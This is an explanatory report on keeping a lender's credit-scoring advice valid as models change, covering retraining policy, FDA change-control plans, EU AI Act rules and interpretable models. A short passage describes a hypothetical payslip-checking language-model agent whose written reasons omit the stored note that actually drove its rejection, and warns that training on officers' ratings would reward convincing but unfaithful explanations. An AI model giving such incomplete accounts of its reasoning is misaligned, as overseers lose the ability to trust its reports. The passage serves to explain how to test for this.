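Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) generated advice from one model, trained a second model of the same type on changed data, and counted how much of the advice the second model rejected. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, advice from the standard smallest-change method failed 98.3% of the time with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the lender's model does. It failed 0.7% of the time with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The logistic regression's accuracy was 94% before the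 update and 95.4% after it, so checking accuracy would not have revealed that nearly all the advice no longer worked.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, ran a similar test on two loan datasets and one of school grades. They compared the standard method with their own, ROAR, which looks for advice that will still work after a range of possible changes to the model. The table gives the share of advice that still worked after the update, and the average effort ROAR's advice required as a multiple of the standard method's.

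| Data and type of change | Model | Standard advice still works | ROAR advice still works | Effort, ROAR ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans, corrected records | Logistic regression | 54% | 94% | 3.1 |
| German loans, corrected records | Neural network | 47% | 72% | 3.3 |
| Californian business loans, different period | Logistic regression | 31% | 98% | 0.9 |
| Californian business loans, different period | Neural network | 52% | 97% | 1.3 |
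| Portuguese pupils, different school | Logistic regression | 29% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Portuguese pupils, different school | Neural network | 48% | 97% | 2.1 |

Roughly half or more of the standard advice failed in most of these settings, but none of the figures is a general rate. For logistic regression on the German loans, Upadhyay and colleagues' result implies a 46% failure rate, whereas Rawal and colleagues report 3.9% for the same type of model, method and correction. The 46% is an average over five splits of the data with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so the choice of split alone can change the result greatly. A lender would have to measure the rate on its own models.

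Advice can also fail when a lender switches to another model of similar accuracy, even if the data stay the same. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested this on two credit datasets. They generated advice from one model and checked it against others whose error rates were within about five percentage points. Advice that asked for the smallest change generally worked less well on the other models than advice that would make applicants similar to real people the original model had correctly approved.

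Some of the advice on the smallest change needed for approval was also strange. One method's advice to an applicant was to have one fewer payment that was 30–59 days late and two more that were 60–89 days late. The model would have approved an applicant with that record, but no sensible loan officer would give that advice.

### The price of advice that lasts

Smallest-change advice is fragile because it takes the applicant only just past the cut-off. Rawal and colleagues prove, for random changes to the model that average out to zero, that cheaper advice is at least as likely to fail as more expensive advice. They also derive a formula for a linear model whose cut-off moves by a distance $\delta$ against the applicants. If the distances by which the advice clears the old cut-off follow an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$, the share of advice that fails is

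$$Q = 1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

The average margin is $1/\rho$. If the lender's advice leaves people 1 point above the cut-off on average, and the cut-off rises by 1 point, the advice fails for $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, of them. With an average margin of 4 points, the share falls to 22%, but applicants have to do more to get that margin.

ROAR chooses advice for the worst model in a set of plausible updates. If the lender expected the weight on debt to end up between 0.3 and 0.7, it would plan for 0.7 and tell the applicant to cut her debt to £4,285 from the start. She would pay off £5,715 instead of £4,000, or 43% more, and the update in the example would not have hurt her. But if the weight had stayed at 0.5, she would have paid off £1,715 more than she needed to.

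ROAR roughly tripled the average effort for the German loans, so it is hard to accept Upadhyay and colleagues' description of the extra effort there as not substantial. For the neural network on those data, ROAR's advice also failed 22% of the time before any update to the model.

Some groups may bear more of the extra effort than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) studied three robust methods, including ROAR, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. It found that advice survives updates more often when it sends people towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes dominate. These regions tend to reflect the behaviour of the majority group, so members of other groups may have to change more to reach them. In most of the datasets with information on group membership, greater robustness went with a larger gap between groups in the burden of refusal, which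 combines how often the model refuses a group with how much effort its members need to reverse a refusal. Stricter settings sometimes widened the gap even after the advice's reliability had stopped improving.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that lenders take on part of the burden. Instead of releasing whichever good model training produces, a lender could train $k$ of them and release one that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen good model would approve an applicant with probability $p$ after she follows the advice, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently chosen models would approve her is

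$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 50%, three models raise this chance to 87.5%. But the lender can release only one model for everybody, and different applicants may need different ones. In the experiments, the group therefore chose the model under which the most advice still worked. Choosing from 10 models increased the share of advice that still worked, and choosing from 100 increased it further, although settings where almost all the advice had failed barely improved.

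They argue that applicants with middling values of $p$ gain the most, which they consider desirable because lending to people who are very unlikely to repay can be predatory. The formula gives these applicants the largest gain only when $k$ is small. With 100 models, an applicant whom only 5% of good models would approve has a 99.4% chance of finding one that does, and she gains far more than someone who started at 50%. A lender that searched long enough on behalf of one person could justify almost any approval, so it would need to limit the search as well as commit to its advice.

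### Advice that expires for other reasons

A lender that freezes its model keeps the weights from changing, but its advice can still go out of date. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, kept the model fixed and let applicants' circumstances follow a trend. Suppose the lender had told the applicant to pay off £4,000, rather than to reduce her debt to £6,000. If interest added £600 during the year, she would end with a debt of £6,600 and a score of 28 − 3.3 = 24.7. The lender would refuse her under the same rule that produced the advice. Giving her a target debt would solve this problem, but a fall in her income could still make the plan fail.

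In De Toni and colleagues' simulations, existing methods, including those designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant, failed more often as the trend grew stronger. Their own method, which forecasts how an applicant's circumstances will change and gives advice for a specified future date, did better but depends on a reasonable forecast. The lender could at least put an expiry date on its advice and tell the applicant which of her other figures it assumes will stay the same.

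Advice can also stop working if enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a website where people share code, so the company advises rejected applicants to become more active there. Many of them use tools that generate activity automatically. GitHub activity then no longer indicates skill, and the next model may ignore it.

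At the lender, the same could happen with savings accounts. Suppose 90 of 100 past borrowers with an account repaid, and the lender approves groups with a repayment rate of at least 80%. It advises refused applicants to open an account, and 100 of them do so with a token deposit and get loans. Nothing else about them has changed, and only 60 repay. The next training file contains 150 repayments from 200 account holders. That rate of 75% is below the threshold, so the new model refuses the next people who follow the advice.

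König and colleagues trace the problem to advice that relies on signs of the outcome instead of its causes. Opening an account with a token deposit does not help a borrower repay, but reducing debt may well help. In their experiments, two common types of advice often became invalid because people followed them, while advice designed to improve the outcome remained reliable in a wide range of settings. To give that kind of advice, the lender would need to know which features cause repayment, and a model trained only to predict repayment does not reveal this. The advice also would not have protected the applicant who cut her debt if the weight on debt rose for an unrelated reason.

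### Reasons that a language model writes for itself

A language model can also write its own explanation. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language, along with an answer. This reasoning may be an incomplete or wrong account of how the model reached the answer, even though it looks like a record of the process. Text that a model writes before its answer becomes part of its input and can influence the answer, but everything else in the input can influence it too. Madsen and colleagues, drawing on research from 2023 to 2025, point out that a model may write plausible reasoning and reach its answer for entirely different internal reasons.

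The lender's payslip-checking agent, which has a stored note to distrust one employer, shows how this could happen. When it rejects that employer's next payslip, its written reasons might mention only an unusual typeface. The lender can apply the agreement test by deleting the note and running the same payslip again. If the agent now accepts it, the note caused the rejection, but the written reasons omitted it. Repeating this with many payslips would show how often the agent omits the note, but not whether it omits other influences that nobody thought to vary.

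More training will not necessarily make the written reasons more faithful, because ordinary training does not check whether they match the computation. If the lender fine-tuned the agent on loan officers' ratings of its explanations, the training would reward explanations that the officers found convincing. An officer who saw only the payslip and the written reasons would probably give the typeface explanation a good rating, because neither mentions the note.

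## Deciding how much the system may change after release

The lender refused an applicant who had spent a year paying off £4,000 of debt, because the model's weight on debt had changed in the meantime. The lender partly controls how often its model changes. It can freeze the model, retrain it at intervals and approve each version before release, or let it keep learning within set limits.

To choose, the lender can measure on old data how quickly a frozen model would have lost accuracy. If the loss is small, it can freeze the model and repeat the measurement every year. If the loss is large but staff could check a new version before the old one became seriously inaccurate, retraining at intervals is the safer choice, because a tested version stays in use between checks. Continual learning makes sense only when conditions change faster than people can approve updates and correct answers arrive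 soon enough to reveal a bad update. A spam filter can meet both requirements, since users mark unwanted messages within hours. The lender's model does not meet the second, because defaults take too long to appear.

Each part of the system that can change needs a separate decision about how much change to allow. These parts include the notes that the lender's payslip-checking agent stores and the approval cut-off, which a manager can raise without changing the model.

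### Freezing the model

A frozen model gives the same application the same answer every day. The lender's pre-release test results still apply to the model in use, and an applicant who follows the model's advice will at least face the same rule. But that rule still reflects the period the training data came from.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured this cost by simulation. They combined four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, which gave 128 pairs. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date $t_0$ and tested it on data from $dT$ days later. They then compared the two errors:

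$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

$MSE$ is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If the lender's model had an $MSE$ of 0.08 at release and 0.10 a year later, the ratio of the later value to the earlier one would be 1.25.

Vela and colleagues found that models deteriorated with age in 91% of the pairs, but at very different speeds. Some models' errors hardly changed for several years, while others rose gradually or jumped after a long period of good performance. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error stayed fairly low but the errors varied more over time, so an average would not have shown the growing number of poor predictions.

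The 91% figure counts every pair that got worse, however slightly, and none of the datasets involved loans, so it is not a forecast for lending. Eleven of the 32 datasets tracked share prices, which put some of the models at a disadvantage. A random forest cannot predict a price above the highest in its training data, so its predictions will eventually be too low in a rising market. However, the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes, which would probably have made the results worse. The lender can learn more by copying the method. It could train a model on loans from five years ago and test it on loans from each year since.

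Once the model is in use, the lender has to monitor its errors as well as its inputs. Vela and colleagues found that some models coped with large shifts in the data, while others failed without one. Regulators may also miss a gradual decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, yet the US adverse event database cannot capture a slow loss of accuracy because such a loss isn't a reportable event.

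Every quarter, the lender could train a new model without releasing it, then compare it with the frozen one on the latest loans whose outcomes are known. If the unreleased model is clearly better several quarters in a row, freezing was the wrong choice. A rise in missed payments during the first few months of new loans would give an earlier but less certain warning.

### Retraining at approved intervals

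Retraining lets the model learn from recent loans, and the pause before release gives staff time to reject a bad version. But each release can flip some decisions by chance and invalidate advice that applicants are already following.

The reasons behind decisions can also change. Vela and colleagues retrained a simple linear model of hospital waiting times at different dates. Depending on the date, patients' age and sex could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference. A hospital that had explained in spring that older patients tended to wait longer might have had to say the opposite in autumn.

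The interval is too long if errors climb towards the end of it and drop after each release. It is too short if new versions change decisions but are no more accurate than the old ones on recent loans, especially if many of those decisions change back the following month. The lender can avoid some of these changes by still training a new model every month but replacing the old one only if the improvement is worthwhile.

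### Learning in use, within limits

Continual learning lets the system respond sooner when the world changes. No person approves each update, so limits in the software have to replace that approval. The software could restrict how far each parameter may move, reject any update that fails a standing set of test cases, and return to the last approved version if errors exceed a threshold.

The lender should limit how far the weight on debt can move from its value in a version that someone has approved, as well as how far it can move in a day. With only a daily limit of 0.01, the weight could still go from 0.5 to 0.7 in 20 days, which is the change that defeated the applicant's repayment plan. If the weight had to stay within 0.05 of the approved 0.5, it could rise only to 0.55. Even then, the applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 6 would score 24.7 and miss the required 25. To protect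 her, the lender would have to give her advice that would still get her approved at a weight of 0.55.

The system also needs to save a copy of the model before every change and record which copy made each decision. Without those records, nobody can rerun a disputed refusal. Being unable to reproduce past decisions is one sign that the lender has allowed too much change. Another is a parameter that repeatedly reaches its limit, which may mean that conditions have moved beyond what the lender approved or that the system is learning from the effects of its own decisions.

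### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation has the most developed procedure for approving changes to a learning system. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to apply again before making significant changes. A predetermined change control plan lets them get specified future changes approved along with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

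The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts of a plan that the 2024 edition set out in detail: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and checking them, and an assessment of their impact.

According to the 2024 edition, a manufacturer lists in the description a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It might plan to retrain on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make each change, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

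The protocol covers data handling, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer keeps test data apart from training data and sets the pass mark in advance. It compares each new version with the original and the previous one, which prevents small losses from accumulating unnoticed. If a version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The protocol also describes how users will learn of an update. A manufacturer that departs from its approved plan would generally be selling the device illegally.

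For the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also considers how the changes might affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA agreed to consider plans for continual learning, but noted their extra complexity and suggested clear boundaries on automatic updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that a plan under the 2025 guidance also does not give general permission for autonomous learning.

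One device changed under such a plan is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The FDA authorised it in 2024. The second version also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but the device uses the old model when these data are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The second version identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of patients without it, up from 86.6%.

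The versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients and disagreed on the other ten. The published percentages imply that eight of these changes were corrections and two were new mistakes. That is a good ratio, but with so few changes it could easily be partly luck.

The pass marks were also low. The plan required the system to identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly rule out more than 80% of those without it. It also required statistical evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse than the old one on each measure. The new version passed comfortably, even though it missed more than half of the patients with the disease. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve, but the fixed pass marks left them less room to interpret the results favourably than if they had been free to choose the measures.

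Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of the plans reported all three main parts and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues regard the low uptake as a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may have had no significant changes in mind.

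Listing changes in advance is harder for a device built on a language model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on devices that can change through their prompts, guardrails or methods of retrieving information, as well as their underlying model. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

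### European rules on systems that change

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means frozen models can fall under the Act too. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so its rules on change matter to the lender.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The lender could weaken the feedback loop its refusals create by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise narrowly refuse.

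Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" but, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation under Annex IV. The Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the system may be in use before anyone outside the company questions a vague plan. In the US, a device manufacturer must first get the FDA to accept its plan.

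Article 43(4) refers to systems that continue to learn after release, and it isn't obvious that this includes a model that its owner retrains every month. The lender would still be wise to describe its retraining in the documentation, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also leaves out changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

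Aviation authorities have been more cautious about learning in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its first machine-learning guidance in 2021, covering only models frozen at approval. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a later proposal for systems that assist or collaborate with people. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but these terms describe how a model learns, not whether it may keep learning in flight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Unless EASA expressly agrees to learning in flight, an aircraft manufacturer should plan for a frozen model.

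### A sample plan for the lender

The lender could adapt the structure of the FDA's plans to its monthly retraining. The thresholds in this example are illustrative, and a real lender would have to set them based on its own data and the harm a wrong decision could cause.

| Part of the plan | What the lender commits to in advance |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New parameter values from monthly retraining |
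| Fixed features | The model type, the approval cut-off and the list of inputs: income, debt and years in the present job |
| Data | Add loans whose outcomes have become known; keep 10,000 recent loans for testing only, and replace the oldest regularly |
| Accuracy test | A fall of no more than one percentage point against both the version in use and the first approved version |
| Churn test | Different decisions on fewer than 2% of last month's applications |
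| Impact assessment | Estimate the harm from wrong refusals and unaffordable loans, and compare the effects on different groups of applicants |
| Failed test | Record the result, keep the present version and refer the case to the credit manager |
| Version record | Save the parameters, training data, random seed, test results and dates of use; attach a version number to every decision |
| Rollback | Keep the previous version, and the software that prepares its inputs, ready to run |
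| Changes outside the plan | Obtain separate approval for a new input, model type or cut-off |

The accuracy and churn limits work together. Suppose that among 10,000 applicants, $b$ get a new wrong decision and $g$ get a correction. The limits require

$$b - g \le 100 \quad \text{and} \quad b + g < 200$$

Adding the two gives $2b < 300$, so fewer than 150 applicants can get a new wrong decision, whereas the accuracy limit alone would allow far more.

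The lender can only estimate the change in accuracy, because it tests a sample of loans. If the two versions disagree on 2% of $n$ test loans, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.02/n}$. With 1,000 loans this is 0.45 percentage points, so the true fall could easily be more than one point when the measured fall is half a point. With 10,000 loans the standard error is 0.14 points. The lender could follow Fibresolve's example and require the whole margin of error to stay within the limit. With 10,000 loans, a measured fall of up to about 0.7 points would then pass.

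Blocking an update can be unsafe. After a large employer closes, the lender may need to change far more than 2% of its decisions, and the churn test would reject a model that correctly did so. The comparison with the first version can be too lenient, because a new model can easily match an old one that has become inaccurate. The lender could require every version to reach a minimum accuracy, but if the economy became harder to predict, every new model might fall short and an even less accurate one would stay in use. The plan therefore sends a failed update to the credit manager, who can approve an exception and record the reason.

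A rollback does not undo the decisions made in the meantime. If the lender withdraws a faulty version after ten days, that version will already have decided about 3,300 applications. The lender can find these in the version record and run the old model on them to see which decisions differ. If churn stayed under 2%, fewer than 70 would differ, few enough for loan officers to review by hand. The lender could offer new decisions to people it had wrongly refused, but it could not simply withdraw loans it had already paid out.

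## Choosing a model whose reasoning can be read

The lender's plan for monthly updates keeps the type of model fixed, so the lender has to choose that type carefully. One option is an inherently interpretable model, which people can explain by reading its computation. These explanations are faithful by construction, unlike post-hoc ones. To stay readable, the model can only use rules of a restricted form, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces its accuracy.

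### Point scores and rule lists

A sparse linear score adds up points assigned to a few facts. Criminologists were writing such scores by hand in 1928, but an algorithm can also learn one from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example produced by the RiskSLIM algorithm. The score uses only five conditions to estimate whether someone released from prison will be arrested within three years. For instance, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to estimated risks of 26.9%, 50% and 73.1%. Anyone with the person's record can calculate the total and see which facts raised it.

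A rule list is a series of conditions that the model checks in order until one applies. Rudin describes a list that the CORELS algorithm learned for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and then for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. A decision tree also checks conditions, but the result of each one determines which is checked next. In both cases, the reason for a decision is the set of conditions that led to it.

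The algorithm has to balance accuracy against length. CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy it will give up to remove one rule. Suppose the lender sets $\lambda$ at 0.01, or one percentage point. A list with three rules and an error rate of 11% gets 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14. A list with 12 rules and an error rate of 9% gets 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, so the algorithm prefers the shorter one. Finding the best list is a hard search problem, but CORELS solved it in under a minute for the Florida records behind the arrest example.

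On those records, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula and more than 130 inputs. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

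*Task 3*, the section on choosing a model in guidance by the regulator ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that people can reason about only a few variables at a time. A model's length therefore matters, and a tree with thousands of conditions may be almost as hard to follow as a neural network.

### Additive models

Rule lists and point scores change in abrupt steps. If two years in a job earns a point, an applicant gains nothing in month 23 and the whole point in month 24. A generalised additive model (GAM) can change more gradually because it learns a separate curve for each fact:

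$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

For the lender, $E[y]$ is the probability $p$ that an applicant will repay. The function $g$ converts it into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that contributions can be added. Each curve $f_j$ turns one fact about the applicant into an amount to add to or subtract from the baseline $b$. The lender's four-parameter model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

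Suppose $b$ is 2.2, which on its own means a 90% chance of repayment. The applicant with an income of £28,000 and a debt of £10,000 gets −0.3 from the income curve, −0.9 from the debt curve and +0.2 from the job curve. Her total is 1.2, or a 76.9% chance of repayment, which is below the 80% the lender requires (a total of about 1.39). The loan officer can see that her debt counted most against her. If the debt curve is at −0.5 for a debt of £6,000, paying off £4,000 would raise her total to 1.6, or 83.2%, and the lender would approve her.

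Separate curves cannot express that a large debt is riskier for someone who has just started a job, so engineers can add terms for pairs of facts and display each as a heat map. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) learn such terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the resulting surfaces are often too irregular for practitioners to check against expert knowledge. Koike instead restricts each pair to a smooth, lopsided hill, and the restricted models came close to the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairs on six datasets.

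A model's individual decisions may be readable even when the whole model is too large to read. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict whether a discharged patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Often fewer than 100 of those terms mattered for any one patient. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, several of them for chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by 4.7. A doctor might infer that the patient's cancer was not responding to treatment, but the model contains only the association between the drugs and readmission.

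### The model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

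Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule described the data correctly, even though asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous without hospital care. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The records showed outcomes after treatment, but the researchers needed to estimate the risk before anyone decided on treatment. A model that relied on this pattern could have led hospitals to send home patients who needed intensive care.

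The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression because they could find the weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairs on 46 facts about patients from one of the project's datasets. Its AUC on test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. In a later talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such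 As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network probably had. Reading one model was therefore not a complete check on the other, even though both had learned from the same patients.

Doctors can delete the asthma term or redraw it. Engineers centre each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole. But deleting the asthma term treats asthma as having no effect, which is also wrong. Nobody can tell from the records how these patients would have fared without intensive care, so medical experts have to supply that knowledge.

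Whether such a pattern is an error depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model suitable for health insurers, but not for decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to know what usually happens to these patients under existing care. A lender could face the same problem if its staff phoned borrowers with past arrears before every payment. Those borrowers might then default less often than others, and the model would associate past arrears with lower risk. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes another additive model for uses such as credit screening, similarly warns that readable rules may reflect bias, faulty measurement or the sampling method.

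### Ruling out a surprise in advance

Staff who read the curves can find a surprising pattern after training. A monotonic constraint prevents some surprises from arising at all, because it allows the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. For income, training would accept only curves that satisfy

$$f(x') \ge f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x' \ge x$$

Suppose the lender has had only a dozen borrowers with incomes near £70,000, and several of them happened to default. Without a constraint, the income curve might fall from +0.6 at £60,000 to +0.1 at £70,000. An applicant whose baseline and other terms add up to 0.9 would score 1.5 at £60,000 and get the loan. After a £10,000 pay rise, she would score 1.0 and the lender would refuse her. With the constraint, the curve can only stay level or rise, so a higher income can never lower her score if nothing else about her changes.

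This guarantee covers every possible applicant, including kinds the lender has never seen, whereas a test covers only the applicants in it. It also holds after retraining if the lender applies the constraint each time. If the model has a term for income and debt together, the constraint must cover the combined effect. Engineers can impose monotonic constraints on models that are otherwise hard to read. Rudin places such lightly constrained models at the opposite end of a spectrum from fully transparent ones.

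The pneumonia model's predicted risk fell above the age of 100, where there were very few patients, and Caruana removed the drop with a monotonic constraint. The same constraint would have been a mistake for body temperature, because both low and high temperatures raised the risk in those data. A curve that could only rise would have underestimated the danger to patients with low temperatures.

### The dispute over accuracy

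Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her argument mainly concerns tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. She reports that simple and complex models often perform equally well on such data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it afterwards. According to Rudin, readable models performed as well as opaque ones, and an additive model she helped develop won a prize.

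Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct faults in the data, which made a larger difference. Rudin has never found a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model, but she develops readable models herself, so this is not independent evidence.

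Theory also gives a reason to expect simple, accurate models to exist. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that the Rashomon set, the set of almost equally accurate models, contains simple models if the set is large, if every complex model in it has a simple one nearby, and if nearby models have similar errors. If the simple model is within a distance $\delta$ of the complex one, and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the simple model's loss is at most $K\delta$ higher.

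To illustrate the scale, they treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones, which they admit is artificial. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{526}$, or more than 99%, of including at least one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to be about ten times as large for the same chance.

Practitioners usually cannot verify these conditions, but if several very different algorithms reach similar accuracy, there are probably many good models, and it is worth searching for a readable one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise in the data makes good simple models more likely. Loan repayment is noisy, for example, because lenders cannot tell from an application whether the borrower will fall ill next year.

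Recent benchmarks show that how much performance is lost by using a readable model depends heavily on which one is chosen. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque methods with logistic regression and decision trees on seven datasets, using macro F1, which combines how many cases of each class a model finds with how many of its assignments to that class are correct. On five datasets, the better of the two readable methods was 1.5 to 4.2 points behind the best opaque one. On the other two, it was 9.8 and 19.0 points behind. On one of the first five, the best opaque model scored 97.4 and a decision tree scored 93.2, but logistic regression scored only 35.8.

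That comparison left out additive models, which may be the strongest readable option. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). EBMs were the best at predicting quantities. They were also slightly ahead at sorting cases into two classes, as the lender needs to do, but most other methods did about as well. No property of a dataset reliably indicated which method would classify its cases best, so the lender would have to try several. The study cannot settle the dispute because it included no opaque models, but the researchers cite a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off. The hospital readmission results also support this view. The additive model with pairs and the boosted trees had nearly equal AUCs, 0.783 and 0.784, while logistic regression reached 0.752.

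For a lender, boosted trees are a more obvious alternative to a readable model than neural networks are. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, and that additive models remain competitive, particularly on small datasets. Rudin's claim therefore seems sound for most lending data, as long as "readable" includes additive models and the lender checks the claim on its own loans.

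The claim is much weaker for images and text. A photograph of a payslip consists of millions of pixel values, and scoring the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, and describes networks that compare parts of an image with examples from training. One such network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, a neural network still computes the resemblance, so people can see which parts matched but not exactly why.

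### Choosing a model with the ICO's guidance

The ICO advises organisations to start with the field they work in and the possible effects on people. In lending, it considers a fully transparent system largely necessary because the standards for justifying decisions are strict. It then advises organisations to assess how accurate and readable their existing system is, as a baseline for judging whether a more complex one's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

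The type of data also affects the choice of model. For data about people's characteristics or behaviour, the ICO recommends prioritising readable models and avoiding opaque ones because of the risk of discrimination. It gives the same advice for less conventional data, such as phone-sensor readings. A lender using location data would have to record what the data were supposed to indicate about an applicant. For biological or physical data, a more complex model may be appropriate, although safety should weigh heavily if mistakes could hurt people.

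The ICO accepts that an opaque model may be the best choice where readable ones are not feasible, as in image classification, speech recognition and video anomaly detection. The organisation must first consider the risks thoroughly and confirm that it can run the system responsibly. It also needs explanation tools that are good enough for the field and give the people affected meaningful reasons. It should record why it chose the model. The ICO describes such tools as often imperfect approximations, so a lender that used a neural network to read payslips should run the agreement test on the explanations.

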